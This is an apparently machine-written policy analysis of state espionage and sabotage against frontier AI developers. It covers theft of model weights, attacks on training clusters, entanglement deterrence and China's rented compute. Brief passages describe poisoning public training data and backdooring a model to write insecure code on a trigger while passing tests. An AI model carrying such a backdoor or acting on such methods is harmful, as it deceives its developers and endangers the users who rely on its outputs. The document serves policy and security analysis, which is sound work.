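# State cyber operations against frontier AI developers: restraint, theft of model weights and sabotage of training clusters

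## What a state could want from an AI developer, or want to destroy

A frontier AI developer is a company or institute that trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Software firms, intelligence analysts and armed forces have begun to rely on these models, so other governments have reasons to steal from the developers and, in some circumstances, to wreck their work. A state could use a stolen password, recruit an employee, tamper with software or, at the extreme, strike buildings. Its choice would depend on what it wanted, which in turn depends on how a model is made.

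### From data to a working model

A developer begins by gathering enormous quantities of data, mostly text and computer code. Little of it is worth stealing. As RAND (2024), an American research organisation, points out in *Securing AI Model Weights*, developers often scrape their training data from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, and a rival can do the same. The smaller private datasets that developers use later to refine a model's behaviour are more worth stealing. An attacker who wants to cause damage can exploit the public data, because anyone can post text where a developer's software will later collect it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, call this a "spray and pray" operation. It needs no break-in, but the attacker cannot control whether the planted text survives the developer's filters or affects the model as intended.

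A state could also want the model's design, which engineers call its architecture, and the software that trains it. Both are small and many employees need to see them, and RAND notes that an engineer can leave with an architecture memorized. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recounts that a jury in the United States convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of trade secrets for China's benefit, including custom hardware designs and software for advanced training. A saboteur could also hide a bug in the training software to slow the work. Banerjee and Aarne leave such attacks out of their analysis but think them "quite plausible", especially in an intense arms race between the United States and China.

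The training run turns data and code into a model. For weeks or months, software feeds the data through the model in batches, measures how wrong its predictions are, and adjusts its internal numbers, called the model weights, to reduce the error. The run takes place on a training cluster, which consists of tens or hundreds of thousands of AI chips, the network that joins them, and the power and cooling that keep them running.

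The largest AI data centers have more power capacity than the city of San Diego uses on average, which is about 800 megawatts. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates the sites' size from satellite images, permits and its knowledge of how companies build them. It puts Colossus 2, the site in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's AI company SpaceXAI, at 1,246 megawatts of IT power, the electrical capacity for computing hardware alone. The site's computing capacity equals that of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. A site at New Carlisle, Indiana, is second by power, at 1,037 megawatts. These estimates are rough. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), dated early November, still listed Colossus 2 second, at 946 megawatts, and Epoch expects about one estimate in five to be off by a factor of more than 1.4. A site's full capacity also does not necessarily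 go to a single training run, because its operator may divide it among many jobs or several customers.

A state could not steal a training cluster unnoticed, but it could disable one in many ways. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) names the cooling systems, the nearby power plants and the software that copes with faulty chips as possible targets. A rival spying on the cluster could also judge how well the training run is going from the record of the model's falling error rate.

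The damage from interrupting a training run depends on checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights and training state from which the run can restart. Developers make them routinely because chips fail in normal operation. If an attacker halts a run, the developer loses the computation since the last good checkpoint and the time it takes to get the machines working again. If the attacker destroys the machines, the developer still has the checkpoint but no machines to run it on. Checkpoints also expose crude tampering with the weights because, as Banerjee and Aarne observe, developers record the model's error at each one and would see a sudden jump. But each checkpoint is another copy that a thief could find. RAND lists additional, less secure copies of sensitive data among the recognised routes to stealing weights, and advises developers to keep all copies on a few closely watched systems.

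Many developers rent computing capacity from cloud companies instead of owning the clusters they use. Amazon owns the New Carlisle site that Anthropic uses, and Oracle owns the one at Abilene, Texas, that OpenAI uses. Competitors also rent from each other. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, an older SpaceXAI site. An attack on a developer that rents may therefore also harm the site's owner and its other customers, and the argument for restraint is based on this risk.

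After training, the weights hold nearly everything the developer paid for. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models of 2023, against an estimated half a cent or less to generate a thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words, with a finished model. A thief pays only to run the model. Doing so also takes chips and knowledge of the architecture, which may be possible to infer from the weights themselves. The thief is also free of the developer's rules, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that whoever holds stolen weights could strip out the safeguards. It also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. The size of the weights gives them some protection, because they run to terabytes and a defender has some chance of noticing that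 much data leaving.

Finally, the developer puts the model into service, usually by answering customers' requests over the internet. The weights must then be on machines that strangers can reach, even if only indirectly. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet protect such a model from the most capable states. An attacker can also collect the model's answers and train another model on them, a technique called distillation, or knock the service offline. Of these harms, developers are probably best prepared for an outage, since it costs them revenue immediately.

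### Four things a state might be after

Information security specialists sort harms into losses of confidentiality (someone reads what they should not), integrity (someone alters what they should not) and availability (someone stops a system from working). Banerjee and Aarne apply that scheme to AI. It describes what happens to the victim, but the attacker's purpose matters more for the question of restraint. A state might want to copy a capability, learn how far a rival has got, delay the rival, or corrupt what the rival builds.

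A state that wants to copy a rival's model needs the weights, or enough of the design and training secrets to repeat the work. A state that only wants to know how far the rival has progressed needs much less. A few executives' messages might be enough, and Hendrycks and colleagues think that a single unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, the office messaging program, would be enough to spy on AI projects at most companies. A government that knows when and where a rival's decisive training run will start also knows what to attack. But it may instead learn that the rival is further behind than it feared, and leave the project alone.

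Delay is worth the risk only to a state that believes time matters. In a footnote, Banerjee and Aarne say they think attacks meant to degrade a model are unlikely at current levels of capability, because the United States and China are not in an urgent race towards human-level AI and AI is not yet essential to developing weapons. They expect that to change. A state that did want delay would not have to attack computers. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) model the rivalry between two AI powers as a contest over inputs, in which each side can try to degrade the other's chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workforce. Their model maps causes and effects without quantifying them, so it can show which inputs an attacker might target but not how much delay would result.

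The subtlest aim is to corrupt a model. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish degrading a model's performance from making it serve the attacker, for instance by training it to write insecure code when it detects a US government project. The victim can often catch a degraded model with ordinary performance tests, but a model that behaves well until it encounters its trigger could pass those tests, and the victim could then deploy it.

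These aims can conflict. A state that relies on stolen copies of a rival's models needs the rival to keep producing good ones, and if it sabotages the training, the model it steals will be damaged too. A government may therefore leave a project alone so that it can keep stealing from it, even if the two don't share a cloud provider.

### Espionage, sabotage, and access that serves both

Espionage is secretly obtaining information without damaging the system it comes from. Herbert Lin, then chief scientist of the computing board at the US National Research Council, called the computer version "cyberexploitation" and stressed that spies normally interfere as little as they can while extracting the information. Sabotage is deliberate damage to a rival's project, whether open or disguised as an accident or ordinary failure. A destructive attack disables or breaks systems, by cyber or physical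 means. Deliberately burning out a power supply is both sabotage and a destructive attack, but secretly poisoning a data set is only sabotage because every machine still works.

Writers draw the line between espionage and sabotage in different places. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of escalation whose lowest rung is spying on a developer's messages, devices and premises. They put the theft of model weights one rung higher, beside covert attacks that degrade training. By the definitions above, that theft is espionage, because the victim keeps its weights and its cluster. Yet the victim loses a lead that may have cost it hundreds of millions of dollars, and it might not react as it would to a stolen email. If governments also come to rank weight theft with sabotage, it becomes harder to argue that rivals spy freely but destroy nothing.

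A victim that finds an intruder in its network may be unable to tell whether the intruder came to spy or to attack. The National Research Council's 2009 study of American cyberattack capabilities divided a cyberattack into a vulnerability, access to that vulnerability, and a payload, which carries out the intended action. Spying needs the same three, and only the payload differs. Ben Buchanan, a scholar of cyber conflict, adds in an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations that the attackers who erased data at the oil company Aramco, at Sony and at the casino operator Sands needed no more access than an intruder with purely defensive motives would have wanted.

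An intruder with administrator access to a training cluster could read the training logs, copy the latest checkpoint, delete every checkpoint, or alter data not yet used in training. The same access can therefore serve different goals, but theft and sabotage also have some separate requirements. Copying weights means moving terabytes out without setting off an alarm. Tampering requires permission to write to files as well as read them, and damaging the cooling may require access to a separate control network. Limiting outgoing traffic, as RAND recommends, makes theft harder but does not stop an intruder who only wants to delete checkpoints.

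States also gain access to networks long before they decide how to use it. Doing so to allow later disruption is called pre-positioning, and the best-known accusation concerns a group that American officials call Volt Typhoon. In a joint advisory, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, US agencies said with high confidence that Chinese state hackers had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations so that they could disrupt them in a crisis. The Chinese government denies this. The agencies based their judgment partly on the choice of targets, which did not fit ordinary intelligence gathering. That evidence would be missing if the target were an AI developer, because both spies and saboteurs have clear reasons to attack one. An intruder who steals the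 weights and leaves the machines running may therefore be holding back from sabotage, or may only have wanted the weights.

### Attackers and targets

Most writing on the subject comes from the United States and treats China as the main attacker, with Russia, North Korea and Iran in lesser roles. This is partly because most of the large AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks are in the United States. China has fewer chips but is also a target. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Having fewer chips can make each site matter more, and Clancy and Naugle's model gives both sides the same options.

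The record of sabotage includes attacks attributed to the United States, so it should be treated as a potential attacker as well as a victim. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's, among the precedents for states interfering with a rival's strategic technology. Neither Washington nor Jerusalem has formally acknowledged Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian centrifuges. Estimates of general cyber capacity also suggest that the United States is an active attacker. RAND repeats a *Washington Post* report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, a suggestion by the director of the FBI that China employs more than 175,000 hackers, and a figure of $400 million to $800 million for North Korea's spending. The Chinese and North Korean figures are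 claims about secretive adversaries, and none of the three measures an ability to break into an AI cluster.

Targets can also be outside the great powers. Clancy and Naugle report that Iran deliberately struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. The data centres had an American owner but were in a third country, an arrangement that rented computing makes common.

The claim that rivals who depend on the same clouds and chips spare each other's training but keep spying therefore has two parts that need separate evidence. The first is that shared dependence restrains states from destroying a rival's means of making AI. The second is that it leaves them as free as before to steal what the rival has made.

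## The argument that shared dependence restrains destructive attacks

The idea that a state might spare a rival's computers because it needs them too is older than the competition over AI. Its best-known advocate is the American political scientist Joseph Nye, who included it in a general account of why states hold back in cyberspace. He restated that account in *Deterrence in cyberspace* (2019), a short article for The Strategist, an Australian security policy website. Deterrence, for Nye, means getting someone not to act by making them believe, through a threat or otherwise, that they would lose more than they gain.

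### Four ways to discourage an attacker

Nye lists four mechanisms: punishment, denial, entanglement and norms. Punishment means the victim threatens to retaliate with sanctions, criminal charges, military force or a cyberattack of its own. Denial means having defences good enough that an attack will probably fail, or recovering so quickly that a successful attack achieves little. Nye thinks denial works better against criminals and small states than against a major intelligence agency, which will get through most defences if it has time. Norms work through reputation, since a state that damages civilian infrastructure in peacetime loses standing if enough governments accept a rule against it.

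The argument about AI relies on entanglement, Nye's word for interdependence in which a successful attack harms the attacker as well as the victim. An entangled state may hold back even if the target has no defences and nobody would retaliate. Punishment and norms both require identifying the attacker, but a state that wrecks something it relies on suffers the loss even if nobody suspects it.

Nye's clearest example is from 2009, when China's armed forces wanted Beijing to respond to American arms sales to Taiwan by selling part of its dollar reserves. The central bank warned that China would lose heavily, and its view prevailed. Nye reasons that a Chinese cyberattack on the American power grid would also hurt China, because China's growth depends on the American economy. He expects entanglement to do little to restrain North Korea, which has few links to the world economy. He also concedes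 that a precise attack on a minor economic target might do the attacker little harm.

The dollar case is valuable because it is rare to know why a government held back. It is weaker evidence about cyberattacks. A government that dumps dollars can predict that the rest of its holdings will lose value, whereas a government that attacks a computer network can pick a narrow target and may have only a vague idea of what else will break. Two Chinese institutions also gave opposite advice in the dollar case. If the army had been able to sell the dollars itself, the outcome might have been different, and military hackers may have more freedom to attack on their own than generals have to sell national reserves.

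Another political scientist, Lindsay (2017), asks in *Restrained by design* why there has been so much computer crime, espionage and political hacking but none of the major damage that many people had feared. He argues that cyberspace is a global institution made of common software, protocols and habits, and that hackers "must cooperate to compete" because they need it to keep working even as they exploit its flaws. Since joining the institution brings both benefits and vulnerability, Lindsay compares cyber conflict to cheating at the margins of an agreement. He calls it bounded vertically but unbounded horizontally, meaning that attacks are limited in severity but not in variety.

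Nye argues that an attacker holds back for fear of harming its own economy. In Lindsay's account, it would also lose its means of attack, since a spy who enters a cloud company's systems by posing as a customer needs the company to keep accepting customers. But Lindsay adds that deception becomes harder in politically sensitive situations, where defence and deterrence are more feasible, so part of the limit he sees on destructive attacks comes from denial and punishment. His account also suggests that there will be plenty of ingenious theft from AI developers, and perhaps quiet tampering with their models, since tampering that breaks nothing would stay within that limit.

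### The premises, applied to AI training

For AI, the argument needs five premises.

1. Rival states, or the AI developers based in them, depend on some of the same clouds, chips or suppliers.
2. A successful destructive attack on a rival's training would damage what they share, or cut off the attacker's access to it.
3. The government considering the attack foresees this damage and counts it as its own loss.
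4. That loss, added to the attack's other costs, outweighs what the government would gain by setting the rival back.
5. Spying on the same rival does not cause a comparable loss.

If all five premises hold, a government that weighs losses against gains will keep spying on its rival but will not sabotage the rival's training. Contracts, sites and supply chains determine the actual extent of dependence, but even complete dependence would not establish the second premise. An attacking government could delete one customer's checkpoints without touching other customers' work. It could also attack a site in one country while its own companies rent from the same cloud provider in another.

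Even a precise operation might hurt the attacker's own country, because a provider that discovered the attack might expel every customer from there. But the provider would first have to decide whom to blame, and the attacker could hope to avoid this retaliation by hiding its identity. Entanglement in Nye's sense requires harm that the attacker would suffer even if it were never identified.

The third premise is doubtful because companies rent computing capacity, while intelligence agencies and armed forces plan attacks. Officers planning an attack may not know that a firm from their own country is training a model in the target building, or they may consider the firm's loss acceptable. The fourth premise depends on how urgent the rivalry is. A government that thinks its rival is a few months from a decisive military advantage might accept damage that it would never accept over ordinary commercial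 competition. On the fifth premise, theft can lead a cloud company to tighten its rules for all customers, but it leaves the machines running.

### An illustrative calculation

A simple formula shows how the premises fit together:

Net gain = p(B − D) − C − qR

Here p is the chance that the attack succeeds, B the benefit to the attacker if it does, and D the harm a successful attack does to the attacker through shared dependence. C is the cost of mounting the operation, q the chance that the victim blames the attacker, and R the harm done by the retaliation that follows.

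Most of these terms appear in earlier work on deterrence. *The Cyber Deterrence Problem* (Brantly, 2018) quotes a list by Charles Glaser, another writer on cyber deterrence, of what makes an adversary easier or harder to deter. The list includes the benefits of acting (B), the probability of getting them (p), the penalties the defender would impose (R) and the probability that it would impose them (q). Entanglement adds D. Denial lowers p and raises C. A norm adds loss of reputation to R, because a state's reputation suffers only if others blame it.

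The following numbers are invented for illustration and have no units. In every row, p is 0.5, C is 5 and q is 0.3.

| Action | B | D | R | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive attack, heavy dependence | 100 | 60 | 60 | −3 |
| Destructive attack, light dependence | 100 | 20 | 60 | +17 |
| Destructive attack, heavy dependence, no retaliation | 100 | 60 | 0 | +15 |
| Theft | 60 | 0 | 10 | +22 |

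In the first row, the attacker has an even chance of a net gain of 40 (a benefit of 100 less self-inflicted harm of 60), which is worth 20. Subtracting 5 for the operation and 18 for expected retaliation (0.3 × 60) leaves it 3 worse off, so it should not attack. As the argument predicts, the same attack becomes worthwhile if the attacker depends less on what it would destroy, while theft is worthwhile in either case because the victim's machines survive and the response is milder.

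In the third row, however, the heavily dependent state attacks because it has no retaliation to fear. Dependence prevents the attack in this example only because the fear of retaliation already provides much of the deterrence. With retaliation at 60, any D above 54 is enough to prevent the attack; without retaliation, D would have to exceed 90, which is nearly the whole value of the prize. A small change in the chance of being blamed also matters. If q falls from 0.3 to 0.2, the first row changes from −3 to +3. So although entanglement can deter an attack even if the attacker would never be identified, a state that holds back partly because of entanglement may still attack once it finds a way to hide.

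The formula counts D only when the attack succeeds, but malicious code that misses its target can still spread to the attacker's own side. It also gives doing nothing a value of zero, but a desperate government would expect to lose by doing nothing.

### Five explanations of the same quiet

If thefts continue for several years but no state destroys a rival's training cluster, shared dependence would explain the pattern, but four other explanations would fit equally well.

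States may avoid sabotage because they fear retaliation. Governments usually answer spying with protests, criminal charges or sanctions, but they might answer a wrecked data centre with force, so a cautious state only spies. States may also be unable to do the damage. Stealing an engineer's password is easier than disabling thousands of machines and keeping them disabled, and a state that cannot carry out an attack is not restraining itself. Or they may lack a motive, since a government that doesn't think it is in a race gains little from delaying a rival.

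Finally, intruders may be saving their access for later. Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen, two American scholars of cyber conflict, observe in a paper for the Cato Institute, a think tank in Washington, that an attack which degrades a network can also ruin an espionage operation that relies on long-term access to it. In the illustrative numbers, an intruder would hold back from a destructive attack worth 17 if it closed off a theft worth 22. An outsider who knew only that the two states shared a cloud could easily mistake that restraint for an effect of entanglement.

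These explanations can all be true, and different states may have different reasons. The best evidence for telling them apart would be a record of how officials decided, like the one from 2009. Former officials have provided something close to this for two American wars. They have suggested that two concerns unrelated to shared dependence may have discouraged the United States from using cyberweapons against air defences in Iraq in 2003 and Libya in 2011: the laws of armed conflict and doubts about assessing the damage quickly.

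Without such records, one has to compare cases that differ in some conditions but not others. Nye gives an example from the Second World War, though he uses it for another purpose. Japan used chemical weapons against China, but Hitler did not use them against Britain or the United States, which could have replied in kind. The comparison is imperfect because the attackers were different, but it points to fear of retaliation as a reason for restraint.

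A comparable test for AI would need a state that attacks clusters it does not depend on and spares those it does, when the owners of both could retaliate equally hard. It would also be evidence for shared dependence if a state became more willing to attack after acquiring its own chips and clouds, with little else changed. If the state is instead restrained by fear of retaliation, it should also spare rivals with whom it shares nothing, and its restraint should end where it can escape blame. If it lacks the capability, investigators should find failed attempts. If it lacks a motive, it should start attacking when the stakes rise, however dependent it remains. If it is saving its access for later, it should leave traces of preparation, such as a hidden foothold in a cooling system that holds no secrets worth stealing, and should use that access when a war begins.

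North Korea shows how hard this is in practice. The United States blamed it for the destructive attack on Sony Pictures in 2014, and its isolation fits Nye's account. But it also had a grievance over a film about its leader. Even without the grievance, it would be unclear whether weak entanglement or less fear of retaliation explained the attack, because a country with so little trade to lose also has less to fear from sanctions.

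### What the data on cyber conflict record

Valeriano and Jensen's paper for the Cato Institute has the most useful counts of cyber operations. It uses version 1.5 of the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset, which the two maintain with Ryan Maness, and covers operations between pairs of rival states from 2000 to 2016. One operation can include thousands of intrusions. The researchers divide operations into espionage, disruption (such as flooding a website with traffic) and degradation (damaging or destroying part of a network or its functions). They also score each operation's severity from one to ten.

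The study covers 272 cyber operations, of which 14.76%, or about 40, were degradation operations. In 89 cases (32.72%), the victim responded with a cyber operation within a year, and 54 of those responses were minor. The study describes 25 of the other 35 as American "active defense" against repeated Russian and Chinese operations. No response scored above six for severity; scores from seven to ten imply sustained national damage and death. Only 11 operations produced a political concession, even a temporary one, and in each of those the attacking state also used other means, such as diplomacy, sanctions or military threats.

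These figures support Lindsay's ceiling but give much less support to entanglement, and the paper explains the restraint differently. It argues that states use aggressive methods sparingly because the methods don't work well, and mentions fear of spreading cyberweapons as a further reason. In the formula, these explanations correspond to a low p or a low B. The paper also argues against a more aggressive American cyber policy, and evidence of restraint helps that argument.

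Version 2.0 of the dataset extends the record to 2020. According to the Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*, it contains 433 incidents, of which 61% were espionage, 28% disruption and 10.7% degradation. Concessions fell to 2.8%. Incidents of severity four more than doubled, to 115. A few incidents scored five or six, and none scored higher. Degradation's share fell, but the number of such incidents rose slightly, to about 46. The smaller share therefore does not mean that states showed more restraint, especially since the researchers rebuilt the data as well as adding years.

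The totals vary slightly between publications. Version 1.5 has 266 incidents in the announcement and 272 in the Cato paper, while Maness, Valeriano and colleagues (2023), in *Expanding the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset (DCID)*, count 429 in version 2.0 instead of 433. These differences would not change the overall pattern, but different rules for inclusion could. EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents*, a European collection, has 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024, about eight times as many as version 2.0. It covers more years and a wider range of incidents, so the difference is not evidence of growth.

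All these collections rely on public information. Valeriano and Jensen acknowledge that there must be countless operations they don't know about, and a secret attack that looked like an ordinary breakdown would be among the hardest to find. US Army Cyber Command and the Naval Postgraduate School also collaborated on version 2.0, and its makers say they can moderate the resulting bias but not remove it. They included American operations when public sources attributed them, as they did for other states. Soesanto (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence Revisited*, is more dismissive of such work in general. He complains of low-quality databases and of researchers who classify phishing emails as cyberattacks, though he does not single out this dataset.

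A larger problem for the question of AI is that the counts include only operations that states carried out, not those they considered and abandoned. A test of entanglement would have to compare rivals that depend heavily on each other with rivals that do not, controlling for hostility and capability. The best-known destructive attacks seem to fit the argument, but they involved bitter enemies, who tend both to trade less and to attack more. The United States and Israel, which are suspected of creating Stuxnet, had little economic stake in Iran, and Iran, which many blamed for the attack on the Saudi oil company Aramco, had no obvious stake in the company's computers. Both versions of the dataset also end before AI training clusters had become an obvious strategic target.

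### Objections from practice and from history

Soesanto, a cyber defence researcher at ETH Zürich, rejects the entanglement argument outright and concludes that "there are no friends in cyberspace." He knows of no cyber example that supports the argument, and offers several against it. Edward Snowden's leaks showed that close allies spy on each other. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would not steal intellectual property by cyber means for economic advantage, but an American indictment later alleged that hackers working for China installed malware at an aircraft servicing company about a month after the agreement. Hackers with suspected links to North Korea targeted Chinese security researchers, although China is North Korea's ally and economic lifeline.

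Most of this is espionage, which would continue even if the argument about AI is right. In a 2020 paper on entanglement, Brantly says explicitly that the mechanism does not apply to espionage or crime. The Obama–Xi agreement is a poor test for another reason, since on Nye's account the threat of American sanctions brought China to sign. Its collapse is evidence against deterrence by punishment at least as much as against entanglement.

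Soesanto's strongest example is from 2017, when an attacker planted Triton, malicious software that disables industrial safety systems, at the Petro Rabigh refinery in Saudi Arabia. The security firm FireEye concluded with high confidence that a research institute owned by the Russian government had supported the intrusion. Russia was courting Saudi Arabia at the time, and a former American intelligence official said that the attack did not match her understanding of Russia's goals. If FireEye is right, friendly relations did not protect the refinery. But entanglement means that an attack would also hurt the attacker, so the case would refute Nye only if an explosion at Petro Rabigh would have seriously harmed Russia, and Soesanto does not show that it would. His complaint about the lack of positive examples is harder to answer, because Nye's best case concerns the sale of dollars and his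 example of a cyberattack on the power grid is hypothetical.

In a thesis on American cyber strategy, Jasper finds that entanglement, like retaliation and denial, lacks the capability, credibility and communication needed to change an attacker's behaviour. These are reasonable requirements for a threat, but credibility matters less for entanglement because it threatens nobody. Communication still matters because a government cannot be deterred by a dependence it doesn't know it has.

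Brantly is more hopeful. His 2020 paper proposes entanglement as an alternative to threats and defences, which have had limited success in cyberspace. But he wants states to build interdependence deliberately, which is a problem for arguments that rely on the dependence that already exists. Companies share clouds and chip suppliers because it is cheap or convenient, and they can stop when prices change, even if sharing was helping to protect data centres from attack.

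The oldest objection is that the great powers of Europe traded heavily with one another in 1914 and still went to war. Nye replies that most of their leaders expected a short war with limited losses. He doubts that the German, Russian and Austro-Hungarian emperors would have chosen war if they had foreseen losing their thrones. This is plausible, but the theory then depends on leaders foreseeing the damage. An official planning to disable a data centre would have to guess how far the damage might spread through companies whose arrangements are partly secret, and could easily underestimate it. States can also be deterred by exaggerated fears, and the political scientist Robert Jervis cites Britain's fear that Germany would wipe out London at the start of a war. A government could likewise spare a cluster because it overestimates its own dependence, and lose that reason for restraint once it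 corrects the estimate.

Pearl Harbor raises a different difficulty, because trade with the United States did not stop Japan from attacking in 1941. Nye thinks the American embargo on exports to Japan was part of the cause, since Japan's leaders came to fear that they would be strangled if they did not take a risk. They also underestimated how well the United States would recover. A defender of entanglement can fairly answer that the embargo had already cut the ties that were supposed to restrain Japan. But this means that dependence restrains a state only while it expects the supplies to keep coming.

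Brantly describes work by Jeffrey Berejikian that applies prospect theory to deterrence. The theory holds that people will often gamble to avoid a loss when they would not gamble for an equal gain, a tendency that would make the danger worse. Even without that tendency, an embargo can make attacking the better choice, because waiting no longer has a value of zero. If waiting is worth −10, for example, a state does better with an attack worth −3. American export controls on AI chips could put China in that position if its government came to believe that it could neither buy the chips nor make them in time.

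## How far rivals depend on the same clouds and chips

If China disabled the training cluster at New Carlisle, Indiana, Anthropic would lose the use of it and Amazon would have to repair it. China's own losses are less obvious, but Chinese companies might rent machines from the same provider, need chips from the same factory, or sell goods to businesses that the outage interrupted. These dependencies differ in strength, and some began to weaken sharply in November 2026.

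### Who trains where

OpenAI and Anthropic train mostly on other companies' machines. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* lists Microsoft, Oracle and the AI chip rental specialist CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Google and Amazon as Anthropic's. Google also trains its own models, using chips it designs itself. Epoch estimates that those chips have the computing capacity of almost 4 million Nvidia H100s, the usual unit for comparing different makes.

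AI developers that rent from cloud companies tend to do large training runs at sites built largely for them, such as New Carlisle and Abilene, so they do not necessarily share machines with the companies' other customers. Cloud companies serve most other customers from shared regions, which are groups of data centres where thousands of businesses rent storage, databases and ordinary servers. AI developers also use shared regions, for example to prepare data or answer customers' requests, but they rarely say which work runs where.

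An attacker who disables the system a cloud company uses to check its customers' identities could lock out every customer, in every country the company serves. Damaging the cooling at a site dedicated to one developer harms fewer people, mainly that developer, the site's owner and the people waiting for the model.

### Chinese developers on rented chips

Chinese firms rent American chips, and until November 2026 they could do so legally on a large scale. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) collects the best-documented cases. In an Indonesian data centre, INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell chips. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, have trained their latest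 language models in Southeast Asia. These deals vary greatly in importance. INF Tech's chips would be enough to adjust a frontier model but, as Tan notes, far too few to train one.

The amount of computing power China rents is uncertain because cloud companies don't publish it. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is roughly everything cloud companies had left to rent after supplying the American developers, and King thinks the lower one is nearer the truth. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, a November 2026 analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that rented machines make up about a fifth of China's AI computing capacity; ChinaTalk's estimate in April was more than a third. Among clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, the November analysis puts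 the rented share at a third, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that nearly a quarter of China's total capacity is rented, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

The location of the rented chips matters more for restraint than their number. ChinaTalk finds that about 94% of the overseas capacity Epoch tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants is at three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Most of the rest is at an Oracle site on the Indonesian island of Batam. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably rent inside the United States as well, but says there is much less information about this. Chinese companies have a reason to avoid American sites, since US agencies can collect intelligence more easily there.

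An attack confined to a cluster in Indiana or Texas would therefore leave nearly all of China's known rented capacity running. The two sides use the same makes of chip and both rent from Oracle, but there is little evidence that they train in the same buildings. China would have more to fear from an attack on Oracle's central control systems, because it could not be sure that Batam would be unaffected.

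The United States would face a similar choice if it considered sabotaging Chinese training. It has no obvious stake in Huawei's site at Horinger, which runs on Huawei's own chips. Sabotage at Batam would damage an American company's property, and one of the Johor sites belongs to a firm backed by the American investor Bain Capital. Tan adds that US law allows intelligence agencies to collect foreigners' data from American cloud providers. Washington may therefore gain more from spying on a Chinese developer that rents from one of these providers than from sabotaging it.

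Much of this shared dependence may soon end. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a US licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies access to the equivalent of more than about 750 H100s. The rule can also apply to chips already in place if a data centre starts using them for such customers, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Oracle had already cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, then cancelled a $150 million contract in Indonesia, according to a press report in the Australian think tank ASPI's *Cyber & Tech Digest* (2026). Weeks earlier, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) had relayed a forecast that China's rented capacity would grow from 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of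 2027.

The rule could also have the opposite effect. Its first version does not cover data centres inside the United States. ChinaTalk raises the possibility that Chinese developers will start renting in Virginia, though it expects the government to close the gap. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) examines a scenario in which Washington deliberately steers Chinese customers to the big American cloud companies. Either development would give China more to lose from an attack on those companies.

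### Chips, and the factory in Taiwan

Chinese developers also rely heavily on foreign chips within China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026) estimates the country's computing capacity by source.

| Source of capacity | H100-equivalents | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
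| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

Foreign chips supplied about two-thirds of the total if the central figures are right and all the rented machines use them. Smuggling is especially hard to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, nearly 50% more than ChinaTalk's estimate.

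New purchases are shifting quickly towards Chinese suppliers. Nvidia has stopped selling its H200 chip in China, where the authorities had in effect blocked its import. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) on Nvidia chips and services in 2027 and may move up to half of that to domestic suppliers, according to a Reuters report relayed by Freedom Bunker's *China's Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026). Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect the shift to go much further. But a large share of sales in a market that Nvidia has left does not show how much computing capacity China will have. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping American export controls, puts Huawei's 2026 output at only 4% of Nvidia's by computing power, even under deliberately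 generous assumptions.

Developers may also train on one country's chips and serve customers on another's. DeepSeek has published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei chips. But Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If DePue is right, the companies must have rented or smuggled the Blackwells.

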